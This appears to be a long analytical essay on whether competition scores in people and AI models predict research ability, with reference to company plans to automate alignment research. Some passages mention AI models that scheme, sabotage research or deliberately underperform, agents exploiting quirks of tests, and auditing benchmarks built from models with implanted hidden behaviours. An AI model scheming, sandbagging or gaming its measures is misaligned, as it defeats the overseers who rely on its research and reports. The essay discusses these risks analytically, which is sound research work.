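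They started with weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI system that knows more than they do. Researchers score a method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score with the method − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

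Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the teacher's answers has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

People chose this problem, prepared the data and set up the scoring. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and analysed the results, and in their first trial they easily beat the human researchers' score. People then inspected the agents' work for cheating. This division of work is close to what the third view recommends. The researchers acknowledged that they had picked a convenient case. As Leike commented, most alignment research is not very crisp, and people need research taste to evaluate it.

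Wen and colleagues doubted that the agents need much taste, if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, because a diverse set of attempts might make up for the lack of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents running many cheap experiments might "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly. This is plausible for weak-to-strong supervision, where a program scores each attempt. It is much less plausible where an expert needs a week to assess each attempt, because a thousand attempts would take about twenty years of expert time.

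Anthropic accepts that the hard part of alignment research may move from having ideas to evaluating them. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be designing measures that agents can improve on without merely exploiting quirks of the test. So people would still need taste, but would use it earlier, when deciding what the agents should optimise.

In August 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, for which public benchmarks exist. It also had one Claude model improve the behaviour of an early version of a stronger one. The company suggested that Claude might align its own successors directly once it is better at alignment research than the best people. But Anthropic pointed out that some failures may be so rare, or so new, that no benchmark measures them. Someone has to notice such a failure before an agent can work on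 raising a score.

Researchers can sometimes make a vague task gradable by planting the answer. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours. They know what they implanted, so they can count how often an auditing method finds it. But as with the lie detector, a good score on planted behaviour doesn't show that the method would catch behaviour a model has picked up by itself.

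### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's current plan is broader than Anthropic's. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI reported that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that people direct and that can complete well-defined pieces of research, even ones that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions. An intern that is excellent at well-defined tasks could therefore still be far from OpenAI's 2028 goal.

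For now, OpenAI's staff set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company categorized its agents' work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. People had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

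OpenAI expects its automated researcher to do safety research too: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." This is surely true of the coding and experiments, which capabilities and safety research share. It is less obviously true of judging results, because researchers can usually measure a model's capability with a benchmark but have no equally direct test of its honesty.

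In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave some reasons not to read too much into models' mathematical ability. He wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He also thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research in particular, but the company does not prioritise this because it considers automated alignment research and AI's role in its own development more urgent. Evidently OpenAI doesn't think extra work on mathematics is the quickest way to get an automated alignment researcher.

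### How the division of labour might change

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied where plans of this kind could go wrong. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch an early and a later stage of automation. They distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. For example, proving a mathematical result is crisp, while deciding what a paper implies about a new model's safety is fuzzy.

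| | Choose the problem | Design the measure | Run the work | Judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial | People | People | Agents | A scoring program, with people checking for cheating |
| OpenAI in September 2026 | People | People, with agents' help | People and agents | People |
| The institute's early stage | People | People | Agents | People |
| The institute's later stage | Mostly agents, with people steering and allocating resources | Agents | Agents | Agents, with people reviewing their assessments |

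Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role in the later stage to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Agents at that stage would need research taste and trustworthiness, and better competition scores alone would be weak evidence of either.

Even in the early stage, running the work involves more than solving well-posed problems. An agent searching another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to test, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small choices affect the larger judgement of whether the experiment was valid. People who make that judgement themselves may already depend on an agent's taste without having assessed it.

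### Carlsmith on empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gave the fullest argument for starting with the part that is easier to check. He borrowed Leike's term but set a higher standard. Carlsmith's minimal product is AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks this is a better target than having people work out, without AI help, how to align a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any person. Building the automated researcher should be no harder, and people might manage it even if they couldn't solve the larger problem themselves.

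Carlsmith's main worry is whether people can tell good automated research from bad, so he sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measure has improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether an explanation fits the data and what it predicts. He includes mathematics here because people have good ways of checking proofs. In "conceptual research", no experiment or formal method can settle the question in time, so people can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy and predicting the future.

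Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, which needed deep new concepts but made predictions that physicists could test. His examples of conceptual research in alignment include attempts to define agency formally and Google DeepMind's 2025 document on its overall approach to the safety of advanced AI. A company has to decide whether such a strategy is good before it can see how the strategy turns out.

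Carlsmith groups the first two kinds of alignment research as empirical, and is fairly optimistic about automating them. People have a good record of evaluating work in the sciences. Alignment researchers also have unusually good experimental access, since they can examine and change a model's internal workings and run experiments at computer speed. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics will also have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

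This gives some support to the third view, but what Carlsmith calls empirical research covers much more than outcome-gradable tasks. One of his examples is the discovery that language models trained to write insecure code become notably misaligned. The researchers had no score to raise, and they had to think of testing the models' behaviour outside coding and then decide what the strange results meant. A system might do very well at problems with a fixed measure and never think of running that experiment. Even if olympiad scores predicted gradable work perfectly, that would cover only part of the research Carlsmith wants to automate first.

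He expects safe superintelligence to require conceptual research, for example to identify new dangers and choose strategies. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build the automated researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. That researcher could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. One experiment would keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce them. Another would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

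People would still have to do some conceptual work before they had an automated researcher they could trust to help. Carlsmith concedes that deciding whether the first automated researcher is safe to use is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk.

Carlsmith also discusses two obstacles that competition scores reveal little about. The first is that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback, whereas competition training can use many problems with known solutions. The second is that a capable system might be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, and could sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were actively scheming. A high competition score wouldn't show whether a later model was,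 because an honest system and a scheming one can both write correct proofs.

### The bootstrapping argument

The third view depends on there being a way to get from gradable research to research that can't be graded, and Anthropic proposes one. If agents found much better methods of weak-to-strong supervision, researchers could use those methods to train agents on fuzzier tasks. Anthropic's example is scoping a research project, where people can give only imperfect guidance. Wen and colleagues put the claim strongly, writing that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision "would unlock bootstrapping on broader non-outcome-gradable problems."

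The argument has four premises, the last of them implicit:

1. Agents can find methods of weak-to-strong supervision that achieve a high PGR.
2. Those methods also work on other tasks and on the most capable models.
3. They still work when the weak teachers are people and the task is fuzzy.
4. A system that learns good judgement this way will use it as its users intend, even where nobody can check.

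The agents' scores support the claim that they can find good methods, but the evidence that those methods work elsewhere is mixed. Anthropic's agents found a method that carried over to mathematics and coding tests, but one of their methods produced no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 in the company's own training system. The company attributed this to the limits of an early trial, which is a reasonable explanation after a single attempt.

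I would put the weakest link at the step from weak models to people. -

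## Do olympiad winners become better researchers?

Economists have followed thousands of IMO contestants into their careers by matching the scores the IMO publishes to databases of doctorates and published research. On average, contestants with higher scores went on to do more research in mathematics, and more of the best research. Whether to expect the same of AI systems depends on why this happens in people.

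### What an extra point predicts

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. Because the sample includes every contestant, even those who did badly, it can show how often high scorers don't become successful researchers, which stories about famous medallists can't. They recorded any doctorate in mathematics, counted each person's publications and citations up to 2015, and noted who had won a Fields Medal or spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), which mathematicians consider an honour.

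They then fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how an outcome changes with each of several other quantities:

Y = β × (IMO score) + (effect of olympiad year) + (effect of country) + error

Y is a later achievement, such as getting a doctorate, and β is the change in Y associated with one extra point. The year terms account for some olympiads being harder than others, and the country terms account for a larger share of contestants going into mathematics in some countries.

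Agarwal and Gaule found a positive β for all six achievements. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the last column gives the expected difference between two contestants one standard deviation apart.

| Later achievement | Average for all contestants | Change per extra point | Change for 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point | 11 percentage points |
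| Doctorate from one of ten leading universities | 7% | 0.5 points | 6 points |
| Mathematics publications | 3.3 | 2.6% | About 33% |
| Citations | 35 | 4.3% | About 60% |
| Speaking at the ICM | 0.9% | 0.12 points | 1.3 points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 points | 0.3 points |

A contestant with an average score had about a 22% chance of getting a doctorate in mathematics, and one with 27 points had about a 33% chance. That is a large difference for nine hours of exams to predict, but about two thirds of contestants with 27 points would still not get the doctorate.

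The correlation between olympiad score and earning a doctorate is about 0.28. Score, country and year together account for only about 15% of the variation in who earned one. Range restriction probably weakens the correlation, because everyone in the study had already passed a national selection.

A group can have more publications and citations because its members do better research or because more of them become researchers. A rough calculation suggests that high scorers published more mostly because more of them became mathematicians. If contestants without a doctorate published nothing, and each extra doctorate brought an average amount of work, the extra doctorates alone would account for about three quarters of the gain in publications.

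Agarwal and Gaule also made a comparison that avoids this problem because it includes only people with doctorates in mathematics. They compared 145 IMO gold medallists and 520 silver and bronze medallists with 9,049 graduates of the ten leading universities, and with all 89,068 people in their database who got doctorates between 1990 and 2010. The medallists, especially the gold medallists, had more publications and citations than either comparison group. The gap was much wider for the highest honours. A gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a leading university.

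This is good evidence that olympiads and research draw on a common ability, since everyone in the comparison had chosen mathematics. The ratio of fifty is less certain, because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal, and one or two more or fewer would change it a lot. Fields medallists also have to be young, which favours people who were already good as teenagers.

Points on the harder problems predicted later achievement more strongly than points on the easier ones. Each point on problems 3 and 6 was associated with an increase of 1.3 percentage points in the chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for problems 1, 2, 4 and 5. A complete solution earns seven points, so it was associated with an increase of about 9 percentage points for a hard problem and 6 for an easier one. This gap could be due to chance, but the estimates for top doctorates, ICM talks and Fields Medals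 are also higher for the hard problems. We would expect this pattern if the hard problems require more of the creativity that research needs.

### Whether the medal itself helps

A medal might improve a career simply by impressing admissions officers or giving a teenager confidence. Olympiad results would then predict research success without measuring anything that research requires.

To separate the effect of a medal from the effect of skill, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above and just below the cutoffs for all three medals. In 2000, for example, contestants needed 30 points for gold and 21 for silver. A contestant with 29 points is probably about as good as one with 30, but gets silver instead of gold. Getting the better medal was associated with a 1.4 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate. The standard error was 2.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly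 be anything from a 3.5-point decrease to a 6-point increase.

Winning a medal probably does little in itself to help someone get a doctorate, though the test can't rule out a modest effect. The results for individual medals are too noisy to use. People just above the bronze cutoff were 11 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate than people just below it, which is hard to explain except by chance. At the gold cutoff, the standard error was 16 percentage points.

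The test also can't be used to measure whether practising olympiad problems makes people better at research. Contestants on either side of a cutoff had presumably practised about equally, so any benefit of practice wouldn't show up as a difference between them.

An experiment would give better evidence. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 620 gifted students from 44 countries, whom national olympiad organisations had nominated. Some took an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics and others studied independently. The trial tested whether advanced training helps such students learn. Finding out whether it also makes them better researchers would take many more years.

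### Where medallists go

Most medallists don't become academics. Yuret (2024), in *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, searched the internet for 2,785 people from 89 countries who won medals between 1986 and 2005. Of these, 1,689 (61%) had a doctorate and 1,080 (39%) had an academic career. Among those outside universities whose jobs Yuret could identify, more than half worked in computing, including software and data science, and nearly a quarter worked in economics, business or finance. Google employed 91 medallists, more than the next four companies combined.

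These figures may slightly overstate the medallists' success. A professor is easier to find online than a lawyer in a local court, and a search that finds the wrong person with the same name will usually find someone prominent. Yuret also had no comparison group of equally able people who never entered an olympiad, so the study can't show that competing made the medallists better researchers.

Yuret's data give some support to Evan Chen's suspicion that many olympiad students go into mathematics because the contests are also called mathematics. Of the medallists whose undergraduate subject Yuret found, 88% had studied mathematics, computer science or electronic engineering. Hardly any had become mechanical engineers or sociologists, though their talents would be useful in both fields.

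Circumstances after the olympiad also make a big difference. Agarwal and Gaule's 2020 study compared contestants who had the same score but came from countries with different incomes. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries, and they had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations. Worse universities and a need to earn money sooner are plausible reasons. Yuret likewise found that, among medallists who became academics, those from richer countries had more publications and citations.

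### Long odds and large multiples

Prizes are a cruder measure than publications, but they allow comparisons across sciences. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) studied medallists from the international science olympiads, who number about 1,000 a year. They won 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes, at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Three in 100 IMO gold medallists won a major prize, 60 times the rate among MIT alumni.

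An earlier draft by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) had lower figures. It credited former olympiad contestants with 107 of the 2,124 major prizes awarded from 2010 to 2023, or 5%. Medallists won at ten times the rate of top-university graduates, and one in 56 IMO gold medallists won a prize, 40 times the rate at MIT. Two of these estimates doubled within a year, so the exact multiples probably depend a lot on which prizes and people one counts, but the advantage is very large in both versions.

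Even so, 97 out of 100 gold medallists win no major prize, and about 90% of the prizes go to people who never won an olympiad medal. The draft compared the medallists with 813,481 people who had been undergraduates at ten leading universities. Roughly 196 of these alumni, or about one in 4,100, won a major prize. A thousand IMO gold medallists would include about 18 winners, at their rate of one in 56. Each gold medallist is more than 70 times as likely to win as one of these alumni, but the universities still produce about eleven times as many winners because they have over 800 times as many people.

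So a recruiter who knew nothing else about two teenagers would be right to choose the gold medallist, but interviewing only medallists would exclude most future prize winners. The 2026 Fields Medals are a small example. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026), Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman had both won IMO gold, while the other two winners, John Pardon and Hong Wang, had not competed at the IMO.

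The advantage also depends on the subject. For the draft, Agarwal and colleagues traced the top 100 scorers from each of five olympiads held in 2000 to see who had earned a doctorate. They also counted the prizes that former contestants had won.

| Olympiad | First held | Top scorers with a doctorate | Major prizes, 2010–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1959 | 65% | About 88 |
| Physics | 1967 | 66% | 9 |
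| Chemistry | 1968 | 66% | 1 |
| Informatics | 1989 | 46% | 10 |
| Biology | 1990 | 48% | 0 |

The biology olympiad's oldest alumni are only about fifty, and prizes tend to come late in a career, which may explain the result for biology. Age can't explain the result for chemistry, because its olympiad is almost as old as the one in physics. Career choice can't explain it either, because top scorers in chemistry were as likely to earn a doctorate as those in mathematics.

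However, a lack of prizes isn't evidence that the chemistry medallists are poor researchers. If a fifth of the 21,243 medallists across the five olympiads were chemists, and they won prizes at the same rate as graduates of the leading universities, about one would have won, which is what happened. Unlike the mathematics medallists, they didn't win at a higher rate than those graduates.

Agarwal and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. Success in experimental science may depend more on laboratories and luck. Mathematics contests may measure something that matters in many sciences, or their winners may be stronger because so many people enter. About 18 million students take part in Brazil's mathematics olympiad for public schools.

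The results outside mathematics are especially relevant because alignment research is not pure mathematics. Former IMO contestants won 11 prizes in other fields, more than the alumni of any other olympiad won in all fields combined. But those 11 were less than 1% of the prizes outside mathematics, compared with the 12.6% of mathematics prizes that former IMO contestants won. Part of the difference must come from career choice, since about 70% of the medallists with doctorates in Yuret's study got them in mathematics.

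None of these studies measured success in alignment research. Agarwal and colleagues mention that Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, all members of OpenAI's founding team, had competed in olympiads. These examples show that medal-level students sometimes become important in AI. They can't show whether such students are more likely to do good alignment research, because they leave out contestants who tried AI research and achieved little, and good researchers who never competed.

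### Early stars and adult stars

A much broader review seems at first to contradict the olympiad studies. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined data on more than 34,000 top adult performers in science, music, sport and chess, and concluded that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are largely different people. In sport and chess, nearly 90% of the people in the two groups combined belonged to only one.

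They worked this out from two percentages. Among athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later did so as seniors. Among international seniors, 28% had done so as juniors. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either:

overlap = 1 / (1/0.18 + 1/0.28 − 1) ≈ 0.12

About 12% of these athletes were in both groups, so about 88% were in only one.

But Güllich and colleagues also report that the odds of reaching senior international level were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other athletes. Fewer than 1% of athletes compete internationally as juniors, so the rest still supply most of the adult stars. The olympiad figures have the same structure, so the review doesn't contradict them. *Why the tails come apart* argues more generally that when two measures are correlated, the highest scorers on one are seldom the highest on the other.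 For example, the baseball pitches that leave the hand fastest are not quite the ones that cross the plate fastest.

In their review, Güllich and colleagues compared children in the top 1% for cognitive ability at twelve with adults in the top 5% for salary in their mid-thirties, and calculated that the two groups are 99% different people. The figure draws partly on the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American study of people who did exceptionally well in mathematics tests as children.

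But the second group is five times the size of the first, so the two would be 80% different by this measure even if every child in the top 1% became a top earner. If childhood ability made no difference, they would be just over 99% different. The reported figure therefore suggests at most a weak link between ability at twelve and a very high salary. Salary is also a poor measure of research, since a mathematician who proves a major theorem on a professor's pay may count as less successful than one who leaves a university for a hedge fund. Güllich and colleagues also cite the same study among those in which exceptional children were more likely than others to become exceptional adults.

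### When contest success seems to hurt

Some people have suggested that contest winners do worse. The best-known example is Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who directed research at Google. Answering questions after the 2015 Vienna Gödel Lecture, he said that Google had used machine learning to study its own hiring and found that winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job". *Being good at programming competitions correlates negatively* (2015), on the blog good coders code, great reuse, reported his explanation. He thought contest winners were used to producing solutions fast, while people did better at Google if they were reflective and made sure things were right.

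The data behind the explanation were weak, although it sounds plausible. Bartholomew Furrow, who had led the engineering of Google Code Jam, Google's programming contest, described the study in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017). He wrote that a team in the mid-2000s had built a model to predict employees' performance from many features, including whether they had taken part in programming contests. The winner of a major contest got the same label as someone who had lost in a regional round, so the study didn't measure the effect of winning.

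Furrow added that the score for a single feature in such a model is hard to interpret. He had once worked on a system that predicted clicks on adverts. It lowered its forecast when the user and the advertiser were both in Germany, possibly because another feature, a German word in the advert, had already raised the forecast too much.

Norvig later withdrew the claim. He wrote that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and "went away" when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who examines many rare events will find some accidental correlations and can then make up a story about them.

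Even a real negative correlation among Google's employees would not have shown that contest skill makes people worse at the job. *Berkson's paradox (2015)* explains why with an example. Suppose a university can measure applicants' ability at contests and at jobs, each from 0 to 100, and admits anyone whose scores add up to at least 150. An applicant who scores 60 at contests needs at least 90 at jobs, while one who scores 95 at contests needs only 55.

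If contest and job scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, admitted students who score 60 at contests will average 95 at jobs, and those who score 95 at contests will average about 78 at jobs. Across everyone admitted, the correlation is −0.5. It is negative because students who are weak at contests had to be excellent at something else to get in, not because contest skill made anyone worse at jobs.

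Companies can't measure job performance before hiring, so they have to estimate it from clues such as contest results. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively (2015)* simulated this, starting with a slight positive correlation between contest skill and what matters on the job. The correlation among the people hired was still positive, at almost 0.2, when the company hired perfectly, but it turned negative when the company gave contest results too much weight.

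Google may well have given programming contest results too much weight in hiring. Furrow recalled getting an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good finish in Code Jam and no experience. Google was also highly selective, and Norvig's *Hiring* (2006) describes its policy of hiring only candidates who were better than its average employee. Among people who have passed such a filter, a useful predictor of job performance can appear unrelated to performance, or even negatively related.

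The same problem affects the most surprising claim in the review by Güllich and colleagues, that among the very best adults, those who did better early tend to perform slightly worse later. They found that 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower citation rankings early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three as adults had Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) at fourteen that averaged 62 points lower than those of players who ranked fourth to tenth. Laureates and other world-class performers had also spent more time on activities outside their main field, which Güllich and colleagues treat as a possible cause of their success.

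Güllich and colleagues rejected range restriction as an explanation for these results because the correlations were negative rather than merely weak. That seems too quick, because selection can turn a positive correlation negative, as it did at the imaginary company. A scientist whose early work attracted little notice must have done something remarkable later to get nominated for a Nobel Prize, so the slow starters among the nominees are likely to be unusually strong. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard, who made this objection to the review and called the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports the objection with simulations and data on chess players and athletes over time.

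Selection may not be the whole explanation, since some early stars may specialise too soon. But data restricted to people who reached the top are poor evidence for that. The IMO study included low scorers as well as high ones, and it found that higher scores went with better careers.

### What a medal signals in a person

An olympiad medal is a sign of more than problem-solving ability. To join the US team at the IMO, a student must do well in two rounds of national contests, a national olympiad with about 500 entrants, and then training camps. Few people put in the necessary years of practice unless they enjoy mathematics and can keep working at problems they can't yet solve. This curiosity and persistence are also useful in research.

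Medallists have years to learn other things before anyone counts their publications. In the 2020 study, nine in ten of the contestants who earned a doctorate in mathematics did so within 13 years of their last olympiad. During that time they took courses, read papers, worked with advisers and learned which problems were worth attempting. Their olympiad scores predict the result of that whole process, including what their later teachers contributed.

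A little algebra shows why this matters for AI. Let R be someone's research performance, P their skill at competition problems, and C their curiosity and persistence, and suppose that:

R = aP + bC

Here a is how much R rises for each extra point of P if C stays the same, and b is how much R rises for each extra point of C if P stays the same. Among people, C tends to be higher when P is higher. If C rises by d for each extra point of P, then R rises by a + bd. Researchers who compare olympiad scores with later careers can estimate a + bd, but they can't easily separate a from bd.

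Suppose that among people, each extra point in a competition goes with one extra unit of research performance, of which 0.4 comes from competition skill itself and 0.6 from the traits that accompany it. A developer then trains a model on competition problems until its score rises by 18 points. Based on the human data, we would expect its research performance to improve by 18 units, but if the training did nothing for the other traits, it would improve by about 7.

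Developers have material for drilling models on competition problems. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* describes an offer of $65 an hour to medallists for creating AI training data. A model that learns from thousands of worked solutions may get a medallist's score without the habits a teenager needs to earn it. The model may have other advantages, such as being able to work for days, but its olympiad score isn't evidence of them.

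People drill for olympiads too, so the contrast with AI is one of degree, and the amount of drilling behind a person's score also affects how much the score can predict. Agarwal and Gaule suggested that contestants from poorer countries might train harder for the IMO because success there brings them larger rewards. If so, they would have less underlying ability than other contestants with the same score, which might partly explain why they later publish less.

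The link between olympiad success and research success in humans could partly apply to AI systems. Gold medallists did better than other people with doctorates in mathematics, who must also have had plenty of interest and persistence, so some of the medallists' advantage probably came from problem-solving ability. That ability could also help an AI system do research if the system solves olympiad problems with methods that work on research problems. The long case analysis AlphaProof used in 2024 may not be such a method.

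## Do AI systems with higher competition scores do better on research tasks?

Competition scores and research ability should be much easier to compare in AI systems than in people. An AI system can attempt olympiad problems and research tasks in the same week, whereas it takes decades to find out whether a teenage medallist becomes a good researcher. Few tests include both kinds of work. One is FrontierScience, a collection of physics, chemistry and biology questions that OpenAI released in December 2025.

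### What FrontierScience measures

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a test with an Olympiad set, written by 42 former medallists and national team coaches, and a Research set, written by 45 doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors. OpenAI published 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research tasks. It kept several hundred others secret so that it could later check whether models had seen the published ones in training.

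An Olympiad question has a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a phrase. One biology question describes cells treated with two drugs, gives the lengths of the resulting RNA, and asks what mainly controls how the cells splice a certain gene. The answer is the speed of the enzyme that copies the gene. The marker only has to compare the model's answer with this one.

A Research task should take a scientist at least three to five hours and requires a long answer. One task is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects the dye's electronic structure, spectrum and reactivity. The marker awards up to ten points for items on a list. For example, an answer gets one point for explaining why the traditional way of making the dye gives chemists little control over those atoms, or half a point for mentioning the limitation without explaining it. An answer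 counts as a success if it gets at least seven points.

GPT-5 marks both sets. Wang and colleagues report that models' marks did not differ meaningfully from people's, but acknowledge that marking against a list of points is less objective than checking for a single right answer.

The Research tasks are still well-posed. Other people chose them, supplied the background and wrote a solution. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the test leaves out how models come up with new hypotheses, as well as any work with real experiments. A system could get full marks on all 60 tasks without being able to come up with a new one itself. So the Research set shows whether skill at competition problems extends to longer and more specialised problems, but solving these is only part of what research requires.

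At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. The two percentages are on different scales, so the gap doesn't mean that AI systems were three times as good at olympiads as at research. A model that earned six points on every Research task would score 0%, but raising each of those results to seven points would bring its score to 100%.

The writers also had to change any draft Olympiad question that one of OpenAI's internal models answered correctly. When a model did well on a draft Research task, the team discarded the task or rewrote most of it. This puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because the team made no such check with Google's or Anthropic's models. GPT-5.2 still came first on both sets. Nobody measured how well human experts do.

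### Ranking the models on both sets

Comparing models avoids the problem of scale, since it depends only on whether the models that do better on one set also do better on the other. These are the launch scores of five of the nine models OpenAI tested, reported by The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, Dataconomy and AI CERTs.

| Model | Olympiad set | Research set | Olympiad rank | Research rank |
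|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 25.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.1% | 12.4% | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 17.5% | 3 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 66.2% | 15.9% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n models, and d standing for the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

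ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank differences here are 0, −2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. GPT-4o was an old model by then and came last on both sets by a wide margin. Without it, ρ is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

With so few models, chance could easily produce either figure. Nine of the 24 possible orders for four models would give a ρ of 0.4 or more. Even with all five models, randomly shuffling the Research ranks would give a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

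The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 also doesn't show that Olympiad skill stops mattering among the best models. The Pearson correlation between the scores themselves is 0.87 with GPT-4o, if its Research score is taken as 0.5%, and 0.33 without it. Removing GPT-4o narrows the range of scores, which alone would lower the correlation to about 0.31. The table suggests that a model that does very badly on Olympiad questions will probably do very badly on these research tasks too, but a laboratory choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for research would have chosen wrongly by relying on the Olympiad set.

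GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the Research set, while the newer GPT-5.1 scored only about 19%. Wang and colleagues call this surprising, but the gap of six percentage points amounts to fewer than four of the 60 tasks. Each model attempted the set 30 times, which evens out luck in individual attempts, but a different 60 tasks might have favoured GPT-5.1. GPT-5 also marked its own answers, and it may have given them higher marks than a human expert would.

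Wang and colleagues also varied how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did before answering. More reasoning raised its Olympiad score from 67.5% to 77.1% and its Research score from 18% to 25%. This is better evidence of a shared ability than the ranking of different companies' models, because only the amount of reasoning changed. But OpenAI's older o3 did slightly worse on the Research set at high reasoning effort than at medium. GPT-5.2's top scores also came from a higher effort setting than its rivals used, which may partly explain its lead.

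Scores rose in the first half of 2026. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* lists results from May, with Seed-2.0-Pro first at 33.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 23.3%, nearly six points above its predecessor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 20%. A small system called Argus scored 13.2% alone and 25% with several agents working in parallel, so how a developer organises the work can matter as much as the model. These systems are all older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do by the end of the year.

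### One general ability, or several?

Researchers can compensate for the small number of models in any one test by analyzing many models and benchmarks together. They often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one such average accounted for about 80% of the variation in a set of standard benchmarks.

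A simple model shows what this would mean for predicting research ability. Suppose that a system's score on each benchmark depends on a general ability g and on something specific to that benchmark:

score = λg + s

Here λ is the correlation between the benchmark and general ability, and s is the specific part. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λs. When both are 0.9, the benchmarks correlate at 0.81, even though neither skill causes the other. Among systems with the same general ability, the correlation is zero.

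Newer AI systems tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI relies on this pattern when it combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, scores about 146 on the index, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scores about 155. This general improvement is enough to make competition scores predict research scores across models released over several years, even if skill at competition problems doesn't transfer to research.

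The differences that remain after accounting for general ability are more relevant to a laboratory choosing among the latest models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that the largest of these differences separated models that were good at long tasks with computer tools, but weaker at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. He called the first profile "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models showed it so strongly. Among models of similar general ability, those that were better at mathematics therefore tended to be slightly worse at the kind of work that research agents do. This pattern may not have lasted, since Claude Opus 5 later got full marks on olympiad problems.

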